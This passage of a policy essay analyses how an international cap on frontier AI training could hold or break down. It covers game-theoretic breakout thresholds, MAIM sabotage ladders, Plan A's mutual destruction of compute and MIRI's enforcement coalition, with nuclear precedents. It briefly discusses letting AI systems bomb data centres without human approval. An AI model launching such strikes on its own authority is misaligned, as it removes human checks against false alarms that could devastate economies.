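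Some of the pressure would be weaker with AI. A bomb that takes three weeks to build might decide the war that prompted it, but a model that takes six months to train can't affect a two-week crisis. The danger would come mainly from a long war or a slow collapse in relations. Stopping would also be easier than in 1914, when an army that halted halfway through mobilising was exposed. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a government could pause a run for a week of talks and lose little more than a week of training. The other side would still need a way to check that the chips had stopped.

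### How much suspicion a cap can survive

Gan's payoffs allow an estimate of how much suspicion would break a cap, though neither Gan nor the nuclear writers make this calculation and its figures are only illustrative. A successful breakout is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and holding back while the other party breaks out 0.6. Let p be one party's estimate of the chance that its rival is already cheating. Suppose also that each party has a 50% chance of responding in time to a breakout by the other.

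If the party complies, it gets 2.5 from an honest rival. Against a cheat, it gets 1.0 when it answers in time and 0.6 when it doesn't, which averages 0.8. If it breaks out against an honest rival, it gets 3.2 half the time and 1.0 the other half, an average of 2.1. If both are cheating, they race and it gets 1.0. The two choices are therefore worth:

complying = 2.5 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p = 2.5 − 1.7p

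breaking out = 2.1 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.1 − 1.1p

Breaking out is better when 0.6p exceeds 0.4, which happens when p is above two thirds. A party that fully trusted its rival would comply, so any breakout here comes from fear that the rival won't.

If the chance of a timely answer falls to 40 percent, complying against a cheat is worth 0.76 and breaking out against an honest rival is worth 2.32. If p is the chance that the rival cheats, complying is then worth 2.5 − 1.74p and breaking out is worth 2.32 − 1.32p. Breaking out is better once p exceeds 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43 percent. Other values give the following limits.

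| Chance of a timely answer | Suspicion above which breaking out pays |
|---|---|
| 35% | 21% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 75% | 90% |

A cap only just above the 32 percent that deters a party which trusts its rival can therefore survive very little suspicion.

False alarms can supply the suspicion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating, then learns of an unexplained surge in power use at one of the rival's data centres. Such a surge would appear in 80 percent of cases where the rival is cheating and 10 percent of cases where it is honest. Out of 100 cases, the rival would be cheating in 10, and a surge would appear in 8 of those. It would be honest in the other 90, and a surge would appear in 9 of those. Once a surge has appeared, the chance of cheating is therefore 8 in 17, or 47 percent.

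The alarm is still slightly more likely to be false than true. The government stays in the cap if the chance of a timely answer is 50 percent, but breaks out if it is 40 percent. A second, independent alarm of the same kind would raise its suspicion to 88 percent, enough to make it break out in either case.

If an honest rival hears about the first alarm, and knows that the other government now puts the chance of cheating at 47 percent and will act at 43 percent, it should expect that government to break out and does better to break out itself. The cap then fails even though neither party wanted to leave it and neither had cheated when the alarm sounded.

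In the calculation, each government must decide at once, which overstates the danger. A government can investigate first. If a month's inquiry would settle the matter, waiting sets it back about a month, which is tolerable unless a month's lead would be decisive.

### The winner strikes

A country that rearms first could use its weapons to stop others from finishing. Schelling wrote that it might bomb its rival's nuclear facilities while it continued to rearm, or threaten to bomb them unless the rival let in inspectors or saboteurs. It might also attack the rival's leadership and demand surrender. He thought governments would do all of this in self-defence. Kahn had written in 1960, in a passage quoted by Ford, that a side with a large lead might feel compelled to "perform a great public service" by stopping the arms race before the balance of terror returned, and that it could do so most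 reliably by stopping its opponent.

Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who thought that nuclear weapons helped to keep the peace, made a related objection in *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1997). He argued that forces able to retaliate after any attack had removed the temptation to move first, and that virtual arsenals would bring it back. He rejected Schell's claim that factories could deter factories, because "only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence", as Ford quotes him. He also worried that an aggressor might seize a city before its victim had rebuilt any weapons, then rely on the victim's reluctance to fight a nuclear war to retake it. If the victim then rebuilt its weapons to match the aggressor's, that would restore the military balance, but the aggressor would still hold the city.

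Mazarr replied that countries were highly unlikely to plan to launch nuclear weapons as they reassembled them. Ford was unconvinced. A country that is losing a war, or is about to lose its monopoly, may not stick to its stated doctrine.

Even a three-month head start in AI would be decisive if the violator could use it to wreck the rival's data centres. The rival's chance of responding in time therefore depends on whether its programme survives as well as on how soon it restarts.

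Unlike a finished bomb, an AI system that has just crossed a threshold may not be immediately useful as a weapon. A system that can find unknown flaws in software might help with an attack within days, but one that can only automate AI research first has to produce something more dangerous, and the rival can use that time to respond.

The United States and China would also keep their nuclear weapons under an AI cap, while the countries in Schelling's essay have given theirs up. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (The National Interest, 2010), Waltz wrote that military relations between states do not change as long as their arsenals can still retaliate after a first strike. If he was right, an AI leader would have good reason not to attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country. That protection would fail if the new AI could find the other side's submarines or disable its command system.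 Parties without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would not have it at all.

### Competition in readiness

In calm times, countries that had given up their nuclear weapons could still compete over who could rebuild them fastest. Waltz thought they would worry incessantly about falling behind, and Mazarr, who favoured virtual arsenals, called unequal reaction times perhaps the most serious problem with such arsenals. Ford expected governments to choose warhead designs that could be assembled quickly, and perhaps to make the parts in advance. Some countries would also start with an advantage. Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, while the United States builds them once and then maintains them, so Russia can probably make far more plutonium cores a year.

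Suppose two parties to an AI cap each have a breakout time of six months and a response time of three. One hires more engineers and gathers its chips into larger clusters, which cuts its breakout time to four months. If it then cheats, its head start is five months instead of three. If the rival makes the same changes, the head start returns to three months, but both parties have less time for diplomacy. A rival that restarts in month 3 has one month, instead of three, to persuade the violator to stop before it breaks out.

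The preparations also look like cheating. Countries would need drills to stay ready, Ford pointed out, and inspectors would have to tell a drill from an actual breakout. A drill held during a crisis might restart the race.

Giving up the drills has its own risks, because skills decay quickly. The United States closed its main plant for plutonium cores in 1989. Its new facility at Los Alamos did not deliver a core until 2003, or one that met the official quality standard until 2007. By 2000 the country had also forgotten how to make Fogbank, a classified material in one of its missile warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. It did not produce a certified batch until 2008. The country lost these skills even though it still had thousands of warheads and a large budget for maintaining them. Ford added that countries would lose such skills at different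 rates, so one might suddenly discover that it had fallen behind, which would bring back the problem of who should start first.

AI developers would probably keep their skills more easily than nuclear weapons engineers. Building permitted models keeps them in practice, so a party might need no special drills. But permitted work would also make competition in readiness harder to stop. A government has to decide to pay for an idle warhead factory, whereas a company that builds a data centre for its customers shortens its country's breakout time without anyone choosing to compete. Chips may also pile up throughout a pause.

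A new data centre is weaker evidence of cheating than a new warhead plant would be, because it may simply reflect ordinary growth. An honest party therefore causes less alarm by building one, but a cheat can offer the same explanation, and inspectors will find it harder to say when ordinary growth has become preparation for a breakout.

A rushed restart would also be less safe. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, expected people out of practice at handling weapons to make more mistakes, and Ford thought slower countries might improvise dangerously to keep up. An AI developer returning to frontier training after several years would be tempted to improvise in similar ways, especially if it believed a rival was already ahead.

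### Better relations and surviving an attack

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, thinks Schelling exaggerated. It argues that governments would weigh the drawbacks before they rearmed, and that the United States and Russia would never have disarmed unless their relations had already improved. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, describes a similar view, that the conditions that made abolition possible would also remove much of the danger. Others told him that this missed the point of latent deterrence, which was supposed to work without friendly relations.

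This reply addresses the fear that leads countries to start or strike first, but it is weaker for an AI cap than for nuclear abolition. Two governments might agree to a cap because they both fear advanced AI, yet still distrust each other as much as before.

The most direct way to discourage a strike by the winner is to make sure the loser can still rebuild after it. According to Ford, nearly everyone who has studied virtual arsenals calls for this. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed burying the facilities deep underground, but Ford objected that a country would have to protect every stage between a stored warhead and a usable missile, while an attacker would need to disable only one. Inspections make this worse because, as Perkovich and Acton point out in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, the inspectors who confirm that a factory isn't making weapons also reveal where it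 is.

Large data centres are hard to hide, even without inspectors, and they depend on power lines and cooling that an attacker could cut. But copies of a model are easy to store in many places, and a country could spread its chips over dozens of sites. This would make its programme harder to destroy, but training across distant sites would be slower, which would lengthen the country's own breakout time.

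If surviving an attack made coming second less disastrous, it would also reduce the pressure to start first. In the suspicion example, with the chance of a timely answer still at 40 percent, raising the value of coming second from 0.6 to 0.8 lets a party tolerate a suspicion of 60 percent instead of 43 percent. Coming second must still be worth less than racing, which is worth 1.0.

Defences could also give parties more time to respond to a violation. Ford thought missile defences would help a country threatened by a violator, but would encourage breakout if the violator had them. Fixing software flaws or preparing for engineered diseases might similarly help a party to an AI cap, though a violator could take the same precautions.

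### Limits, hotlines and graduated answers

Agreed limits on readiness are the obvious way to stop parties from competing over it between crises. Perkovich and Acton distinguish virtual arsenals, which countries could rebuild in weeks, from a "surge capability" that would take months. They want nuclear establishments to jointly study which capacities each country could tolerate in the others. If the limits also made breakout times more equal, the slower party would have less reason to start first. But the limits would do little to restrain a party that had already crossed the cap.

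Ford doubted that countries could ever equalise how fast they could rearm. Their warheads, procedures, regulations and conventional forces all differ, and a single technical advance could put one of them ahead. An AI cap has an advantage here because inspectors can count chips in declared data centres and the parties could limit how many work together. But they can't count or limit unpublished algorithms or the skill of a research team. The limits would therefore slow the competition rather than end it, and a party that hid extra chips would gain more as the others became less ready.

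A hotline addresses only the danger that someone starts first by mistake. It can't protect a data centre or stop a company building one. It also has to offer more than reassurance, because a cheat and an honest party would both deny cheating. Suppose an honest party would open a suspect site within days nine times in ten, and a cheat only twice in ten. A government that put the chance of cheating at 47 percent after an alarm would lower it to about 16 percent once the other side opened the site, even before the inspectors reported. The incident channel agreed by the United States and China in September 2026 would be more useful with a right of prompt access to suspect sites.

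Graduated responses would let a party answer a violation without beginning an all-out race. Michael O'Hanlon, in work for Brookings (2012), wanted any abolition treaty to include clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Schelling mentioned a more drastic version, a crash "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small deterrent forces and keep the treaty's inspectors in place. Parties to an AI cap could agree that a confirmed breakout entitles the others to train models up to the violator's level, but no further, with inspectors present. That would reduce the pressure to start first, because each party would have an agreed way to catch up. It might also restrain a party that had pulled ahead, if it could see that the others were about to catch up.

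Improvised steps are more dangerous than agreed ones. Perkovich and Acton warn that a country might begin rebuilding during a crisis just to show resolve, and so provoke its adversary into racing to match it. Blair was more hopeful because he thought forces already returned to readiness would stabilize the later stages of rearmament. Ford replied that if ready weapons are so stabilizing, it is hard to see why anyone should give them up. The AI version of Blair's argument has the same weakness, because it relies on systems above the threshold to stabilize a cap that exists to prevent them.

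None of these measures deals with a country that wants the forbidden capability for its own sake. Ford noted that some countries have wanted nuclear weapons to hold off a stronger conventional army, and such a country might accept a nuclear-armed rival in exchange. The problem is probably greater with AI, because a system above the threshold might bring medical advances or economic growth no matter how many other countries had one. A government that came to value those benefits more than the cap would break out even if it were sure its rivals would match it.

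## The case for threatening sabotage or the destruction of compute

The case for threatening sabotage is that a government that wants the forbidden capability for its own sake may not mind if a rival gets it a few months later, but would mind if the rival wrecked its attempt. Most people who propose this agree with defenders of mutual latency that there should be several AI developers rather than one, but they think the threat to match a violator is too weak.

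Matching a breakout and stopping it depend on time in different ways. In the earlier example with two equal parties and six-month breakout times, a party that detects a breakout after two months and matches it crosses three months behind the violator. If it can instead cut off the violator's data centres within a week of detection, neither party crosses and the cap holds. If a breakout takes only two months, a party that matches it still crosses three months behind, but stopping the violator is no longer possible because it has already crossed by the time it is detected. A party that relies on stopping violators therefore wants breakouts to be slow.

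Stopping a violator doesn't require equal latency. A country with few chips can't match a leading developer, but its spies and hackers might still ruin a training run.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival permanent dominance. Because each power could do this to the others, none could expect to finish such a project alone. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

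The threats form an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage, then covertly degrade a rival's training runs. If the rival carried on, the state would move to open cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles or bombs. States need no treaty to make these threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat already existed, and wanted governments to make it more predictable.

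*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an essay on the website LessWrong, separates the prediction that states will sabotage one another from the recommendation that they prepare to do it well. The recommendation could be wrong even if the prediction is right, because preparation might make attacks more common without making developers more careful.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most developers have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Defending against all this would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

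The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate after it. MAIM works by pre-emption, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. The victim doesn't need to know who the saboteur was, because a developer whose training runs keep failing loses time whether or not it knows who is responsible.

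Critics doubted that MAIM had a usable red line, meaning a clear point at which a state would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis, a researcher who has worked on a treaty against superintelligence, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years under most projections, and that better monitoring would let states draw an earlier line.

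They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Crossing a red line on automated research would also be harder to recognize than a blackout, because a laboratory can hand over its research to AI one task at a time.

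The other main worry is war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called the threat of sabotage coercive and warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that any race to superintelligence would create the same danger. They expect agreed escalation ladders and regular talks to reduce it. That is plausible for the lower rungs, but preparing for sabotage brings some danger of its own, because a hacker who enters a power company's network to prepare for sabotage looks much like one preparing for war.

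Rehman and his colleagues also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. In Gan's example, a violator risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32 percent chance of a timely answer deters it. If sabotage merely puts the violator back where it was under the cap, nothing short of certainty deters it. If the violator also loses 0.1 from the failed attempt, the required chance is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88 percent. The figure falls back to 32 percent only if the violator loses 1.5, perhaps because sabotage destroys its data centres as well.

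Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can help even when it fails to deter. A determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They think few states would persist against a robust response, and they see MAIM as a way to delay the danger for some years while governments build something more stable.

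### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a more stable arrangement in the form of a story. In the story, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain eventually join.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained the deal in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The parties would forbid rapid self-improvement by AI but let capability rise slowly, under limits that each could verify. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI that outperforms the best human experts. The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make more capable AI safe.

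Developers would publish nearly everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries could then catch up, which the authors want because they fear one company or one president controlling all the powerful AI. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others see what they were doing. Mutual latency is therefore part of the design. The open projects would also keep advancing fast enough to stay ahead of any secret one, which they couldn't do under a complete halt.

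Meanwhile the stock of compute, the computing power available for AI, would keep growing. Kokotajlo gives the example of a developer that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away by 2033 because it would have so many more chips. The deal would have shortened the breakout time so much that nobody could respond.

The authors' remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the data centres that the other has built since it began. They suggest two methods and would use both:

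- New chips would work only while they received a code from the rival country. American chips would need a code from China, and Chinese chips one from the United States.
- New data centres would stand in third countries within the rival's reach. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If troops came to seize a site, its staff would presumably wreck the chips first.

Kokotajlo contrasts this with Chinese missiles hitting data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which could easily start a world war. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the two governments would let chip factories sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments could trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The authors think these methods would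 find nearly all existing chips.

Plan A doesn't depend on a rival restarting quickly. Once the new data centres are destroyed, both sides have roughly the chips they had before the deal. In Kokotajlo's example, a breakout that would have taken a month in 2033 would again take closer to a year, though still less than that because algorithms would have improved in the meantime. The other party could use that time to negotiate or to resume its own development. The planners of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants among nations so that a seizure would not leave any country behind. Plan A instead puts each country's data centres where its rival can attack them.

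### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks Plan A may fail and leave everyone worse off. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings, because the deal pauses software progress at the brink of an intelligence explosion while the chips that would speed one up accumulate.

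His figures come from the plan's own supplement. Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 625 times as fast in 2040. The third column below shows what happens to an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

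| Deal collapses in | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of the explosion | Length if a tenth of the work can't go faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 37 days |

The last column allows for an objection from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, who pointed out that some research steps take a fixed time. If a week has to pass between an attempt and its result, more chips won't shorten the week. The one-tenth share is only illustrative, but it shows how much the extreme figures depend on every step speeding up. Even so, 50 days is less than the three months the earlier examples allowed for detecting a breakout and restarting.

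Knowledge of dangerous algorithms also accumulates under Plan A. Companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the consortium of governments then decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the forbidden ones almost immediately. The number of possible violators also grows during the 2030s, as more companies and countries acquire enough chips and software to start an intelligence explosion.

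Davidson concludes that the pause becomes unstable, because one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive lead, and anyone who fears this is tempted to go first. Davidson also concludes that if the deal collapses, the race that follows is more dangerous than the one it postponed.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the deal could raise that risk a great deal by supplying the missing chips.

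### The decision to destroy

The case therefore depends on whether governments would carry out the destruction. They would have to detect a violation and act on it within days, and Davidson doubts that they could. A violator might disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, fly in troops to defend its data centres, or copy its models and research to safety before losing the hardware. Adding more parties makes enforcement harder. If Europe also had advanced data centres and put some of them within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy those.

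He worries most that a government able to act would choose not to. The fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking, which is what deterrence is for. Under Plan A the same fear discourages the honest party from destroying the cheat's data centres, because it would lose its own in return.

The balance of chips makes this worse for China. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each country also stores its pre-deal chips where the rival can't destroy them. The United States has 80 percent of those chips and China has 8 percent. Mutual destruction would leave only the stored chips, so China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth. An American government thinking of cheating would know that China had little to gain from carrying out its threat.

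A violator that lost its data centres could soon replace them if it still had working chip factories, and could soon replace the factories if it had billions of robots. Plan A therefore also puts factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy. By the 2030s, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

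He suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres on detecting a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anyone checked it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that nuclear forces deter partly because they can survive an attack, whereas data centres that are vulnerable by design may tempt one side to seize them early and the other to use them before it loses them.

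Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge, and says they should be, because governments would otherwise threaten each other's compute over disputes such as tariffs. He wants a threat that governments would carry out only to prevent something worse than losing the data centres, such as a rival's imminent takeover of the world. He expects ordinary diplomacy to deal with other disputes.

Kokotajlo also describes how this could go wrong. A new American president favours faster AI development, and companies claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their own economies. The United States bets that they won't act and goes ahead. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risks, and the other countries would hold back only if they thought the danger was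 modest. That is reassuring only if they judge the danger correctly, and he says bad judgement by regulators worries him most.

### Restricting chips instead

Davidson would instead begin by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, the parties would still have to build the chips before they could have a very fast intelligence explosion. He also thinks this starting point makes it easier to change course, because governments can allow more chips later if software progress proves too risky, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already built.

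Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative and would be happy with it, but he prefers the original for several reasons. Governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful chips would also let developers use safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Davidson concedes that growth through hardware is probably safer while the deal lasts, and that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

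A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement favoured heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and thought these alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Whether to impose them depends largely on how long the deal is likely to last. Extra chips are useful for safety if the deal will probably survive until the parties have learned to control superintelligence, but dangerous if it will probably collapse first.

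### Disputes short of destruction

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical blog post, argues that Plan A contains only half of an agreement. The plan explains in detail how governments could see and destroy each other's compute, but offers almost no procedure for deciding how they may use that compute.

The post takes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic objects that states sign agreements to avoid settling every dispute by threats, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for resolving trade disputes as an alternative. But a rule acceptable to Washington may be unacceptable to Beijing, and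 neither would readily give other countries the deciding vote.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thinks open research and mutual destruction would be a large improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise in each case. That may be so once the system exists, but governments first have to agree to let a rival be able to wreck their economies. The critic points out that either side could use the same power for other ends. A country that depended less on chips might gain an advantage if everyone lost them. The warning signs are also less clear than with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts.

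Plan A also assumes that governments will go on fearing superintelligence for more than a decade, but Davidson expects presidents to change and public support to fade. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo says it would still carry roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

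### A coalition that would use force

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants a much stricter cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, at monitored sites. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

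At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, and a hundred thousand would need about seven hours. Cheating with a small hidden group of chips would therefore be slow, but a government that took over a large monitored data centre could break the limit within hours. It would still be far from superintelligence, since developers had already completed much larger runs by 2025 without reaching it. Other governments would therefore have time to act, and the ban on research is meant to stop better algorithms from shortening that time.

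If any state, signatory or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, the members would normally start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its programme, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. They would not build a superintelligence of their own in response, because the team expects an uncontrolled one to kill everyone, including its makers.

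The threat would be strong against a small country, which could hardly resist both great powers. It would be much weaker if the violator were one of the two, because the other would have to threaten a nuclear-armed state with attack. Baruch's penalties had the same weakness. The coalition's inspectors, numerical limit and agreed right to act should make a mistaken attack less likely than under MAIM, but war with a great power would be just as dangerous.

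### Speed, reversibility and the risk of war

The table compares the three proposals with matching.

| Response | What the others must do in time | What they can undo | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Cross before the violator's lead becomes decisive | A restart, until someone crosses | Low at first, higher if the leader attacks its rivals |
| MAIM | Disable the project before it crosses | A pause in sabotage, but not a bombing | Rises with each step up the ladder |
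| Plan A | Disable the new chips, perhaps within days | Possibly the withholding of codes, but not destruction | Lower if the codes work, higher if troops have to seize the sites |
| MIRI's coalition | Apply pressure, then disable the project before it crosses | Sanctions, but not a bombing | Low against a weak state, high against a nuclear power |

Matching is the easiest response to start, because a party can begin on its own territory and stop if the alarm proves false. But matching can't restore the cap once someone has crossed it, whereas a successful attack on a data centre can. If the suspicion was wrong, though, the attacker has destroyed an innocent country's property and perhaps killed people. In the earlier example, a single false alarm led a government to put the chance that its rival was cheating at 47 percent. A government might reasonably recall its engineers on those odds,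 but bombing anything would be reckless.

Withheld codes might offer a middle option. If chips stopped without a code and restarted once they received it, a government could suspend a suspect project for a few days while inspectors visited. The rival would probably suspend the first government's chips in return, so both would lose some business but keep their hardware. Plan A treats the kill switch mainly as a last resort. A reversible one would be easier to use, but also easier to misuse in a trade dispute.

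Even complete destruction would not remove the need for matching, because both sides would keep their older chips and everything they had learned during the pause, and either could restart the race. It would be slower than a race with the chips of 2040, but on the scenario's figures China would have a tenth of America's compute.

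## What happened when rivals stood close to a forbidden weapon

Nobody has tried any of these arrangements on AI, so the evidence has to come from other weapons. This evidence is an imperfect guide, mainly because AI might help its owner build the next system faster, which a bomb doesn't do. A rival that gets a bomb a year late can often still restore the balance, but a year might be far too long with AI.

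### Argentina and Brazil

In the late 1970s, military governments ran both Argentina and Brazil, and neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries from building nuclear weapons. Both wanted to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits easily. An enrichment plant can make fuel for reactors or, with more work, material for a bomb. Brazil agreed to buy German nuclear technology in 1975, and its armed forces later started a secret programme of their own. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) quotes a 1978 Brazilian security document, which stated that the ability to build a bomb would increase the country's "bargaining power".

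Argentina enriched uranium before Brazil did. The head of its atomic energy commission announced on 18 November 1983 that a pilot plant at Pilcaniyeu had succeeded in doing so, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of a book by Matthew Fuhrmann. Brazil made a similar announcement in September 1987. Neither country produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, so both were probably years away from one.

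In May 1982, during the Falklands War, White House staff warned that a humiliating defeat would make Argentina almost certain to build a nuclear bomb and lead Brazil to want one too. Britain won the war a few weeks later, but neither Argentina nor Brazil built a bomb.

At first, neither Argentina nor Brazil could see much of what the other was doing. This changed under the civilian presidents who succeeded the generals, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. Each president toured the other country's enrichment plant, and Sarney wrote to Alfonsín before announcing that Brazil had succeeded in enriching uranium. In July 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the International Atomic Energy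 Agency (IAEA) inspects both.

Brazil and Argentina did not have to give up enrichment, and Brazil still has nine sensitive fuel plants spread over several states. The two countries have kept much of what they would need for a bomb for 35 years, while monitoring each other, without a breakout. This is the closest precedent for what defenders of mutual latency want for AI.

The case of Argentina and Brazil weakens the argument against mutual latency more than it supports the argument for it. Schelling expected latent powers to live with hair-trigger plans to rearm, and that didn't happen here. But it is hard to show that the threat of being matched deterred either country, because neither seems to have needed much deterring. They had settled their main quarrel, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979, and both had returned to civilian rule before the inspections began. Both were also deep in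 debt, and building a bomb would have done them great harm abroad.

The United States and China have much more to quarrel about than Argentina and Brazil did. ABACC also has an easier job than AI inspectors would have, because uranium, unlike an algorithm, can be weighed. The order of events applies best to AI. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil visited each other's nuclear plants several years before they signed a treaty, so they had some idea of what inspectors would find.

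### India and Pakistan

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Pakistan had begun its own nuclear weapons programme two years earlier, after losing a war to India, and by the late 1980s it could enrich uranium for weapons. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no agreement capped what they could build. In the years after India's explosion, both refrained from testing or declaring a weapon.

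India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. An AI cap could fairly easily include a similar agreement. It wouldn't stop a government that had decided on war, but it would make it harder to pass off a strike on a rival's data centres as routine enforcement.

In early 1990 an uprising in Kashmir brought India and Pakistan close to war. Each government believed that the other could assemble a bomb quickly, and neither could rule out that the other already had. Fuhrmann calls the effect of this uncertainty "deterrence by doubt". President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals in May, and the crisis passed.

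The political scientist Devin Hagerty argued in *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia* (1995) that each side's knowledge of the other's nuclear capability had kept the peace. Others credit Gates, or doubt that either government meant to fight. The crisis is at least hard to reconcile with Waltz's view that only finished weapons deter, unless both countries already had some. That October, Bush could no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan didn't possess a bomb, and the United States cut off most of its aid to Pakistan.

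Mutual restraint ended in 1998. India announced three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. India's lead lasted 17 days, about as short as any government planning a breakout could expect. In 1995, American satellites had spotted India preparing for a test, and pressure from Washington had helped to stop it. In 1998 India hid the work better, and American intelligence missed it.

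Indian leaders must have expected Pakistan to respond, but they were also thinking of China. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that India had a nuclear-armed neighbour which had attacked it in 1962. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains why a rival's threat to build the same weapon can fail in such cases. When North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, it probably expected this to make South Korea keener to have one, but it was more worried about the United States. A promise by South Korea never to build a bomb would not have changed the North's mind.

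A matching test by Pakistan also did little to weaken India's position, because India already thought Pakistan could build a bomb. India's new governing party had promised during the election to make the country a nuclear power, and the proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests made waiting look risky.

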